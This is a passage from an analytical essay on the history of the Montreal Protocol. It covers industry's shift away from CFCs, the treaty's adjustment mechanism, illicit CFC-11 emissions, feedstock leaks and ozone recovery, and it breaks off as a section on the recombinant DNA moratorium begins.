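The three-country example shows why payments and penalties work best together. At a cost of 10, a country gets 8 inside the treaty and 12 outside, so a trade penalty of more than 4 is enough to make it join. If one country instead faces a cost of 20 while the others still face 10, a large enough penalty would force it in, but it would end up with −2, worse off than if nobody had acted. If the others pay it 3, it ends up with 1 and has a fair reason to join. It would still get 12 by staying out, so the penalty has to exceed 11. In Barrett's view, countries accepted the trade restrictions as legitimate because the restrictions enforced a deal that was fair to poorer members.

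### Whether governments really acted on the numbers

Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer who worked for the US government from 1992 to 2001, doubts that governments decide this way. He writes in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008) that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis strongly influenced American policy on Kyoto. Agencies with different duties and values argued until they reached a position, and Congress was hostile to regulation. President George W. Bush also distrusted multilateral agreements and had ties to the oil industry. When one of Magraw's staff asked Bush in 2001 why he would not sign Kyoto, Bush answered, "It wouldn't be cool." Magraw heard this from three people who were present, though they remembered the exact words differently.

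Magraw's objection is about climate policy, and the comparison with ozone weakens it, because Reagan's administration also disliked regulation but still backed the ozone treaty. Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough idea of who would gain and who would pay, not that they studied tables. However, almost any decision can be made to fit a "rough idea" afterward. The ozone case is more convincing because officials wrote down their estimates at the time.

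In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), Peter Orszag, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, and Terry Dinan, its adviser on climate policy, accept that perceived domestic costs and benefits matter, but they dispute what follows for climate change. They argue that paying China to cut its emissions, as Sunstein suggests, would make the deal better for China but worse for the United States. They also think the damage estimates badly understate the risk of catastrophe, because the estimates turn an uncertain but enormous loss into a small, certain one. Governments might accept much higher costs if they thought of cuts as insurance.

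Neither point undermines the explanation of Montreal, where payments to poor countries were tiny compared with the benefits, and the ordinary health effects justified action even without a catastrophe. But the second point shows a serious limit to relying on self-interest, because governments that act on the payoffs they perceive may do too little about a danger if their estimates barely count its worst outcomes.

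Historians challenge this view more directly, arguing that the analysis followed the policy. Grundmann credits the treaty to a coalition of scientists and officials in the EPA, the State Department and other agencies that overcame White House resistance. Di Gregorio (2024) compares the Reagan administration's ozone policy with its dealings with Canada and finds that similar starting points led to very different outcomes.

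The dates lend this challenge some support. Negotiations had been under way for about five months when Moore wrote to ask for a paragraph on costs and benefits in the administration's background paper. The EPA finished its formal study, *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), almost a year after governments signed the treaty. In 1987 the Senate was already urging Reagan to stand by the "original position" of the United States, so the country had taken a position before the economists' work could have shaped it.

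But that position was in danger because the White House budget office opposed the aggressive controls that the EPA wanted, and the administration had to choose. The Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a paper dated five days after Moore's memo, defines the goal as a policy whose benefits outweigh its costs and describes the possible costs of inaction as enormous. Benedick, on whose history Grundmann relies, called the economists' study "a major break" in the dispute because it found that the benefits far outweighed the costs, even by industry's own estimates. The analysis helped the American policy survive opponents who would have cited high costs as a reason to abandon it, though it probably did not create the policy.

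## The view that a few producers with substitutes made the ozone treaty possible

Cuts in CFCs could be as cheap as the EPA expected only if substitutes were available. One explanation of the treaty's success is that they were available, and that governments had only a handful of producers to win over. Jehn writes that the main producers changed their minds only after they had found substitutes. Others argue instead that companies had known of promising chemicals for years but had no reason to develop them until governments limited CFCs. Each account is right about only some uses of CFCs.

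### Who made CFCs and what people used them for

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, count fewer than half a dozen major CFC producers. DuPont was the largest, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. Its rivals included ICI in Britain and Atochem in France. There were also smaller producers, and in 1988 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission's Bureau of Economics counted five producers in the United States alone. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that thirteen companies from around the world worked together to test substitutes. The Soviet Union and China also made CFCs.

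CFCs brought in about a billion dollars a year, but their makers did not depend on them. Jehn points out that chemical companies still had many other products to sell after giving up CFCs, while a fossil fuel company would have almost nothing left to sell without fossil fuels.

Having few producers also made the treaty easier to enforce. McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, explains that negotiators chose to limit production and trade because users were scattered and extremely hard to monitor. They defined a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, so officials could calculate it without inspecting equipment such as refrigerators.

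The alternatives to CFCs varied widely by use. In the table below, the shares of American use are EPA estimates, and the price ratios are assumptions from the National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992). Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are chemically similar to CFCs but do less damage to ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine.

| Use | Share of American use in 1985 | Main replacements | Price compared with CFCs |
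|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosol sprays | About 5% of CFC-11 and CFC-12, down from 56% in 1974 | Hydrocarbon gases, pumps, roll-ons | Lower |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 63% of CFC-12 | HFCs, HCFCs | Two to three times as high |
| Foams | 86% of CFC-11 | HCFCs, hydrocarbons | Twice as high for HCFCs |
| Solvents | All CFC-113 | Water-based cleaning, soldering that needs no cleaning | No simple ratio, since many firms changed the process |

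### From resistance to a phase-out

DuPont showed some caution before anyone linked CFCs to ozone loss. In 1972 it invited other manufacturers to discuss what happened to the gases after their release. Nineteen companies then set up a programme that eventually spent at least $20 million on research, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

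The industry nevertheless fought hard after Molina and Rowland published their warning. Manufacturers paid for full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested the two chemists were Soviet agents. A DuPont spokesman said businesses connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. DuPont also promised to stop making the gases if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, without specifying who would judge the research.

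The industry lost the argument over sprays first. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in aerosols, and others followed. Rival firms advertised pumps and hydrocarbon sprays as safe for the ozone layer. The EPA found that worried consumers and producers began the move away from CFC sprays well before the ban. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone*, a May 2026 blog post, is therefore wrong about American sprays when it denies that consumers' choices had much to do with solving the ozone problem, though it may be right about refrigerators.

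European companies had the same substitutes but behaved very differently. Andersen and colleagues report that European aerosol makers denied alternatives were available while selling CFC-free sprays in the United States. In 1987 cosmetic and other convenience sprays still accounted for more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage each substance does. A cheap substitute had been on sale for over a decade, but many companies ignored it when there were no limits.

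The American ban left DuPont with too many factories. Inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. DuPont spent about $70 million in the late 1970s looking for substitutes for the remaining uses. Its scientists identified several, but all were too toxic or too expensive. DuPont stopped funding the research after forecasts of ozone loss fell and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. Richard Heckert, who later became DuPont's chairman, explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

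By 1986 new rules looked likely again. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act on a 1980 proposal to limit other uses of CFCs. A settlement required the agency to propose a decision by May 1987. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group that DuPont had helped to found, was a party to the settlement, so the industry knew the deadline. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began reviewing the evidence. They concluded that growing production would significantly deplete ozone under almost every scenario they tested. Steed and the Alliance's director also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted.

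That September DuPont endorsed international limits. In a position statement, it argued that only cooperation among countries would be effective, because the problem was global and controls raised questions of trade and fairness. DuPont then wanted to cap production at existing levels. It preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted to phase out CFCs within ten.

DuPont was still resisting deep cuts after governments had signed the Protocol. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper, quotes Heckert writing to American senators on 4 March 1988 that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 24 March, days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. McFarland had been the panel's only member from industry. Maxwell and Briscoe think the new findings only sped up a change that the company had begun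 in 1986. Similarly, an ICI manager said at the time that it had long been clear CFCs would eventually disappear.

### Whether the substitutes were ready

DuPont did have candidate chemicals before 1987, as Jehn's account suggests, but it had no products it could sell. Refrigerator makers had no reason to pay several times as much for a gas that cooled no better, so DuPont had no reason to build factories to make it. This is probably the best explanation of why DuPont did not act in the 1970s, a question posed in a business-school case study from INSEAD (2026).

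Limits on CFCs removed both obstacles. DuPont already expected limits when it revived its research in 1986, before governments signed the Protocol. It spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. In 1988 people in the industry did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a, the main replacement in refrigeration, before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start production by the end of 1990. Car makers helped by promising to use the gas as soon as they could get it, although regulators had not yet approved it.

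Cost estimates for substitutes also fell. DuPont had expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. A team of experts assembled by the EPA in 1987 estimated that making them would cost three to five times the price of CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Five years later the National Academies assumed a multiple of two to three. These were all projections, and DuPont's was for a selling price, which is higher than a production cost, so the real fall may have been smaller.

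Governments could narrow the remaining gap by making CFCs more expensive. From 1990 the United States taxed them at $1.37 a pound, about twice their price at the time, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *CFC Phaseout*. The tax roughly tripled what buyers paid, so a substitute at three times the old price became competitive. It had little effect on the price of a finished appliance, since the gas was a tiny part of the cost. Appliance manufacturers worried more about supply. When DuPont announced its phase-out, a spokeswoman for refrigerator and freezer makers told the Los Angeles Times (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*) that the change would be manageable if they could be sure of getting a substitute in commercial quantities.

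Falkner disputes the view that governments forced companies to innovate. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes, so they depended on the producers to tell them how quickly CFCs could be phased out. Once companies had shown that substitutes were feasible, governments could agree to deeper cuts. Falkner is right that governments and companies influenced each other after 1987, but this does not explain why DuPont suspended its research when the threat of regulation faded and resumed it when the threat returned. Those two decisions are the best evidence that the prospect of limits came before the work on substitutes, at least for refrigerants.

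Companies then moved faster than the treaty, which required only a freeze from mid-1989 and a first cut of 20% in 1993. Between 1987 and 1990, industry sales of CFC-12 fell by 46% and sales of CFC-11 by 39%, according to figures published by the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate convention. Part of this was easy because, as McDonald had pointed out, countries other than the United States could make their early cuts simply by restricting sprays.

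### How electronics companies replaced CFC-113

Electronics companies seemed to have a much harder problem. They solder components to circuit boards using flux, a chemical that helps the metal bond. Flux leaves residues that can corrode the board or cause short circuits, so companies washed the boards afterward. Lea (1988), in *Restrictions on the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons for Cleaning Soldered PCBs*, wrote that they cleaned almost all soldered boards with CFC-113 and urgently needed to solve the problem. According to the trade publication I-Connect007, the electronics industry used about 70% of all CFC-113, or some 43,000 tonnes in 1986.

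DuPont planned to sell these customers a new solvent that they could use in the same way, but they did not wait for it. In January 1988 AT&T announced a water-based method that cleaned boards as effectively as CFC-113. AT&T and Nortel, a Canadian telecommunications company, then joined the EPA in organising a group of companies to develop and share replacements. Some of them changed the flux so that its residue was harmless and the boards did not need washing. They were partly inspired by engineers at a Ford factory in São Paulo, who had made a less corrosive flux from local plants. The EPA and the group later published manuals explaining the methods to other companies. An environmental manager at one electronics company told Maxwell and Briscoe that it had moved early because "the writing was on the wall".

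The evidence on cost only partly supports the common claim that this case proves precaution is cheaper than expected. *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt 2000) compares forecasts of marginal cost, the cost of avoiding one more kilogram, with later market prices. Forecasts from May 1986 were much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12 but slightly too low for CFC-113, and forecasts from August 1988 appear to have been too low for CFCs in general. A market price reflects what the most reluctant buyers will still pay, so it can stay high even if most companies have switched cheaply. Still, the electronics industry shows how quickly users can find a replacement when they have to, but gives little support to the idea that the replacement will cost less than expected.

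The new methods also had drawbacks. Water-based cleaning uses a lot of energy and requires long drying times, as SMT Magazine (2015) reported, and some companies had turned to other hazardous solvents, such as trichloroethylene. *New Soldering Process for Electronic Assemblies Requires Less Energy, Reduces Waste* described one no-clean method as suitable for only about a third of the wave-soldering machines in the United States.

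Cost estimates for the whole phase-out varied even more. The National Academies put the cost at about $2 billion a year for the United States. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* estimated $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for refrigeration and air conditioning alone. Such forecasts tend to be too high, but not always. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) examined 25 environmental and workplace safety rules and found that officials had overestimated the total cost of 12 and underestimated that of 6.

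### Whether DuPont wanted a new market

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont backed limits because it expected to profit from them. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. The substitutes would be specialised chemicals that needed advanced engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so only a few large companies could make them, and they could charge more. But nobody would buy the substitutes unless governments restricted CFCs everywhere.

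Limits could also make CFCs more profitable while they were still sold. Palmer and Quinn (1981), in *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, estimated that an American cap would cost the economy at most $342 million but could transfer up to 12 times as much from CFC users and their customers to others. When the EPA implemented the Protocol, it gave most of the permits to existing producers in proportion to their past output, so they stood to gain from the higher prices. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, later said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

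DuPont's executives denied that money had influenced the phase-out. One told Congress that nobody had mentioned the financial effects during the week of the decision. This is hard to believe, because the company had studied the commercial side of a phase-out for two years, and its later behaviour also suggests that money mattered. In January 1990 DuPont testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", a prediction now in the Cry Wolf Project's collection of industry warnings. In 1991, with its substitutes moving towards the market, DuPont's executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the timetable. They cited new scientific findings, which may also have influenced them.

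Some opponents of regulation went much further and claimed that chemical companies had invented the ozone scare to sell new products. That claim fails to explain why the same companies fought the theory for twelve years. The profit motive is a good explanation for DuPont's support of a treaty once it expected limits, but DuPont did not create the pressure for those limits.

The plan also worked less well than DuPont had hoped. DuPont lost its most profitable remaining CFC business when the electronics companies stopped buying CFCs. Congress taxed away some of the gains and limited HCFCs, which DuPont had expected to meet as much as 40% of the demand for CFCs. Andersen and colleagues estimate that HFCs and similar chemicals replaced CFCs in only about 15% of the old uses. In the rest, users switched to other processes, contained the chemicals better or did without.

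### The price of haste

The producers looked first for chemicals that customers could use in much the same way as CFCs, so they favoured close chemical relatives, which had some of the same faults. HCFCs still contain chlorine and destroy some ozone. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but some warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same amount of carbon dioxide.

Scientists warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22 might soon become unacceptable. Falkner writes that officials and companies largely ignored such warnings because they wanted replacements on the market quickly. They had a reason to hurry, because CFCs were worse for both ozone and the climate. Weight for weight, HCFC-22 causes about a sixth as much warming as CFC-12. DuPont argued that many users would keep buying CFCs if HCFCs were not available.

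But there were better options for some uses. In 1992 Greenpeace brought together engineers who built a refrigerator that used hydrocarbons as the refrigerant. They had a prototype within a few months, and more than a billion such refrigerators are now in use, according to the Rapid Transition Alliance. Large chemical companies had little reason to look for this kind of alternative, because hydrocarbons would not have given them a specialised product to sell.

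Governments agreed in 2016 to phase down HFCs too, and the companies that made them were already preparing the next replacements. The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours, which DuPont had spun off in 2015, asked the EPA to help it promote its new refrigerants and hold off more environmentally friendly ones. Andersen, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* that getting rid of HFCs faster would cost less than the present schedule, partly because new cooling equipment is cheaper to run.

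## How the ozone treaty was built to tighten as the science changed

The limits governments accepted at Montreal in 1987 were too weak to protect the ozone layer. Industrialised countries had to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by mid-1998. Molina and Rowland's calculations implied that even half the output of the early 1970s would eventually have raised the amount of CFCs in the air to 5 to 15 times its 1974 level.

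By the end of 1992 governments had agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 1996, without needing a new treaty. Negotiators in 1987 had been unable to agree on deep cuts, but they had agreed on a quick way to make them later. This is why some argue that the treaty's design mattered most.

### How the parties change a limit

Articles 2 and 6 of the treaty set out the procedure for an adjustment:

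1. The parties review the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990. At least a year before each review they convene panels of experts, who have a year to report.
2. If somebody proposes a change, the secretariat sends it to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. At the meeting, the parties make every effort to reach a consensus.
4. If they fail, they can vote as a last resort. The change needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.
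5. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it. Unless the parties choose another date, it takes effect six months after they receive formal notice.

Countries are normally bound only by rules they have ratified, but adjustments to the ozone treaty bind every member without ratification. A government that cannot accept an adjustment has to leave the treaty.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), as printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities, originally required a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. This gave most of the power to a few heavy users, such as the United States and the European Community. In 1990 governments replaced this rule with the double majority through the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment* (1990), which also created the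 Multilateral Fund. Since then, a majority of either developing or industrialised countries has been able to block a change.

The parties have always agreed on adjustments without a vote. That makes the effect of the voting rule hard to measure, although a government has less reason to hold out if it knows the others can outvote it.

The 1987 text also made it harder for governments to use new evidence to cancel the final cut than to deepen it. The 50% cut would take effect unless a two-thirds majority representing two-thirds of total consumption decided otherwise, while deeper cuts required a majority representing only half of consumption.

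### Adjustments and amendments

Governments cannot use an adjustment to add a chemical, create a fund or rewrite a definition. These changes require an amendment, which countries have to ratify.

At London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992, governments adopted both kinds of change at the same meeting. The dates show how much time ratification took:

| Meeting | Adjustments took effect for all parties | Amendment took effect for countries that had ratified it |
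|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 | August 1992 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 | June 1994 |

The London adjustments took a little over eight months to take effect, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), while the London Amendment took more than two years. Even then the amendment covered only some countries, with 65 ratifications by the end of July 1993, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). The handbook gives 1 January 1994 as the date the Copenhagen Amendment would take effect if 20 countries had ratified it by then. Too few had, and it took effect on 14 June 1994, according to the United Nations' *Entry into force of the amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (1994).

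This is a fairly good test of the design, because the same governments were acting on the same evidence. Adjustments saved between nine and seventeen months and bound all of them. Gaps in ratification could also carry over to later decisions. At Copenhagen, governments brought forward the phase-out of carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent they had added to the list in London, but the earlier date bound only countries that had ratified the London Amendment.

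Governments found a way to put pressure on countries that were slow to accept new controls. The London Amendment treats a country as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted, so it faces the trade restrictions on non-parties for that chemical.

The current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* incorporates adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018 and amendments from five meetings.

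### How the limits on CFCs changed

The table shows how much of the original group of CFCs an industrialised country could consume each year, as a share of its 1986 consumption, under the three versions of the schedule.

| Starting in | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| July 1993 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| January 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
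| January 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| January 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| January 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| July 1998 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| January 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A country that used its full allowance in the 1990s would have consumed a total of 8.25 times its 1986 amount under the Montreal schedule, 6.45 times under London's and 4.5 times under Copenhagen's. The difference would have kept growing after 2000, because the Montreal schedule allowed half the 1986 amount a year indefinitely.

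Contrary to the usual story of steady tightening, the London schedule was looser on paper than the original until the end of 1994, because it dropped the 20% cut due in July 1993. This probably made little difference, since CFC sales had already fallen by much more than 20%.

In the London adjustments, governments also committed to review the schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it. An early draft for Copenhagen, kept by the Ozone Secretariat, included the option of a 50% limit from January 1995, the same as London's. A revised draft from the secretariat had 25% from January 1994, with the number in square brackets to show that it was not yet agreed. The meeting adopted this limit, and the final version is in the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen* (1992). India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* attributes the earlier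 phase-out to reports that ozone loss was accelerating.

Even under a limit of zero, the parties could allow production for uses they agreed were essential, and they did so for asthma inhalers. Developing countries had extra time, but their CFC production for most uses was also due to end by 2010.

Between 1987 and 1992, scientists confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole, DuPont promised to stop making them, and substitutes came onto the market. These developments, not the treaty's procedure, made governments willing to tighten it, and they would probably have agreed to deeper cuts under almost any treaty. The procedure let governments act faster, set a date for the next decision, and gave them a way to bind countries that would have been slow to ratify.

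The option to tighten the treaty later may also have made the 1987 agreement easier to reach. Britain could accept moderate cuts while the United States expected to ask for more later. Companies could see that the first limits were unlikely to be the last, which gave them a reason to start work on substitutes before they had to.

### Who advises the parties

Three assessment panels report to the parties. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the atmosphere, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the effects of ozone loss on health and nature, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers alternatives to the chemicals and their cost. The parties can ask the panels questions between the regular reviews. For example, the Ozone Secretariat lists separate answers from the science and technology panels to a request about emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas.

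The science panel works much like an academic review. Hundreds of experts contribute to its latest report, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The panel's four co-chairs work at the University of York, NOAA, NASA and the University of Rwanda. NOAA's timetable shows that the authors began assembling in early 2025 and sent drafts to outside reviewers twice. They met in Geneva in July 2026 to review the executive summary, which was due to reach the parties' secretariat in September. The full report was due at the end of December.

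The technology panel is more unusual, because many of its experts come from industry. Governments nominate members, who are supposed to give their own views rather than those of their government or employer. The panel's committees cover particular uses, such as foams, refrigeration and fire protection.

Governments needed industry's engineers because few other people could tell them what was possible. For example, the people who had learned to make circuit boards without CFC-113 worked for companies such as AT&T and Nortel. Having such engineers on a panel also makes it harder to mislead. European aerosol makers could hardly have claimed that they had no alternatives to CFCs if the panel's engineers knew about the CFC-free sprays those same companies sold in the United States.

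But these engineers may also have reasons to give biased advice. They may exaggerate how hard it is to replace the old chemical if their employer sells it, while those whose employer sells a substitute may recommend a ban too early or overlook a cheaper alternative that would earn the company nothing. The panel's rules require members to disclose their interests. Including companies with competing interests also helps, because each has a reason to challenge the others.

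The treatment of halons suggests that this worked. These fire-extinguishing gases seemed especially hard to give up because lives depended on them. In London, governments planned to end production by 2000, with exceptions for essential uses. Fire-protection engineers, who might have been expected to defend halons, then helped show that users released much of their halon in tests and training rather than in fires, and that recycled stocks could cover many of the remaining needs. In Copenhagen, governments moved the end of production to 1994, two years earlier than for CFCs.

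The arrangement works less well when no company gains from correcting a mistake. For example, industry estimated that chemical plants leaked little gas, and decades passed before atmospheric measurements showed that the estimate was far too low.

### Bringing in a gas that does not destroy ozone

In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, used the treaty for a different purpose, to limit HFCs because they warm the climate. This required an amendment because HFCs were not on the treaty's list.

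Most developing countries had to freeze their use of HFCs in 2024 and must cut it to 20% of a baseline by 2045. A second group, which includes India and several Gulf states, has until 2028 to freeze its use and must reach 15% by 2047. Industrialised countries must reach 15% by 2036. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the Kigali Amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

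Carbon News reported that 164 parties had ratified the amendment by about 2025. Every country belongs to the Montreal Protocol, so more than thirty parties had still not ratified the amendment after nine years. But now that the treaty controls HFCs, the parties can speed up the schedule by adjustment, which binds every country that has ratified the amendment. If Andersen, Hu and colleagues are right that a faster schedule would cost less than the present one, governments already have a simple way to adopt it.

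### The factories that kept making CFC-11

The treaty relies on governments to report how much their countries produce, import and export, and gives nobody the right to inspect a factory. Every country had agreed that by 2010 it would stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make foam. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* notes that reported production had been close to zero since then.

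Scientists can check such reports by measuring the air. If *B* is the amount of a gas in the atmosphere and *L* is its average lifetime in years, then about *B*/*L* of it breaks down each year. This means that

yearly emissions = yearly change in *B* + *B*/*L*

CFC-11 lasts for about 50 years in the atmosphere. If the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes, it loses about 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released about 60,000 tonnes that year.

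Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFCs, so some emissions were expected, but these should shrink as the old products disappear. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had instead risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes since about 2012. The most likely explanation was that somebody was making it again.

Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, helped find the source by talking to foam makers in China who said they used CFC-11. In 2019, scientists with measuring stations in South Korea and Japan traced around half of the increase, and possibly more, to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up inspections and enforcement. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise.

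That quick response limited the damage. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* used computer simulations to estimate the effect of a slower one. Ten years of illicit production for foam would have delayed the disappearance of the ozone hole by a few years, because the foam would have kept leaking CFC-11. Continued emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year would have delayed recovery by well over a decade.

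The treaty survived a serious violation, but its own reporting system did not catch it. Scientists detected it about six years after the emissions began to rise, with instruments used mainly for research. They were also fortunate that two stations were downwind of the source, since large parts of the world have no stations close enough to locate a source.

### The exemption for feedstocks

Companies can cause more lasting harm without breaking any rules, because the treaty's limits do not apply to feedstocks, which are chemicals used up in making other chemicals. The 1987 text did not exempt feedstocks, but the London Amendment excluded them from the definition of "production". The same amendment added carbon tetrachloride, an important feedstock, to the list of controlled chemicals.

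The exemption seemed safe at the time because little of a chemical should reach the air if a factory turns it into something else. The University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* explains that industry expected only about 0.5% to escape and thought use would decline.

Neither expectation was right. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put typical emissions at 3.6% of production, about seven times the 0.5% originally assumed. Feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Refindustry's *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery*. Some of the growth came from making the refrigerants that replaced CFCs, and some from plastics and materials for electric car batteries.

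The researchers estimated that if factories keep leaking at the present rate rather than only 0.5%, the ozone layer at middle latitudes would recover about seven years later, with a range of six to eleven. By mid-century, the extra emissions would also warm the climate as much as about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

These are projections, and companies could still reduce the leaks. But the leakage estimate has a firm basis, because researchers calculated it from measurements of the air, as they had with CFC-11, not from factory reports. There may be further gaps in the reports, since *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* found signs that companies making HFCs were producing more CFCs as by-products than governments had declared.

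The parties can adjust the treaty's limits on production, but those limits don't cover feedstocks, because the treaty's definition of production excludes them. To include them, governments would apparently have to amend the definition and wait for countries to ratify the change. They could act faster by requiring better equipment at home, since the treaty allows any country to set stricter rules than it requires.

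The system for noticing problems worked much better here than the system for fixing them. Governments had been warned. The science panel's 2022 assessment had already found that some feedstock chemicals were escaping in larger amounts than expected. Two years earlier, in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) had called on policymakers to close the treaty's gaps after scientists found unexpected emissions of several CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and HFCs.

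### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The amount of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000. It has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 assessment projects that, if countries keep their present policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

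The University of Bristol says feedstock leaks would delay recovery in the middle latitudes from about 2066 to 2073, but WMO expects ozone there to recover by 2040. The dates probably refer to different things. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* gives 2066 as the year when the chlorine and bromine available to destroy ozone should return to their 1980 level. Ozone itself can recover sooner, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone.

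The expected date for chlorine and bromine is now much later than 2049, scientists' 2006 estimate. Part of the delay comes from better estimates of how long the gases last, rather than from new damage. The rest comes from unexpected emissions, feedstocks and leaks from old equipment.

We can infer little about any of this from a single year's ozone hole. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades. At its worst, about 37 million tonnes of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50 million for 1990–2010 (WMO 2026, September bulletin). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest by area in 48 years of monitoring. It covered an average of 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October, more than twice the area of the United States (NOAA 2026).

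Ozone-depleting substances decline too slowly to explain that difference. If they have taken a quarter of a century to fall a third of the way, they cover only a little over 1% of the total distance each year. The cause in 2026 was the weather. The large-scale atmospheric waves that usually disturb the ring of winds around Antarctica were unusually weak in August and September, so the cold area in which chlorine destroys ozone was larger than normal. Steinbrecht, Weber and colleagues (2026) write that ozone worldwide also varies mostly because air moves around, over periods of less than a year.

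The trend is easier to see after accounting for the weather. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that in the same weather the 2026 hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chemical levels of 2000, when there was more chlorine. That hole was also shallower than the worst holes of ten or twenty years ago. Newman added that in recent years the hole has tended to form later in the season, another sign of healing, although in 2025 the losses began relatively early.

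Separating a small trend from such large swings takes decades of consistent measurements. In September 2026, Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* reported a WMO warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing. The treaty requires the parties to review its limits every four years, but they can tighten them in time only if the measurements continue.

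## The view that scientists can restrain themselves: the recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1974, some leading recombinant DNA researchers asked every laboratory in the world to hold off on the experiments that worried them most, including some of their own. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory did, although no law required it and nobody had fallen ill. CFC makers, by contrast, fought the ozone theory for about twelve years before they accepted limits. The moratorium is the best evidence that researchers can manage the dangers of their own work, but it depended on conditions that most fields lack.

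### What biologists could do and what they feared

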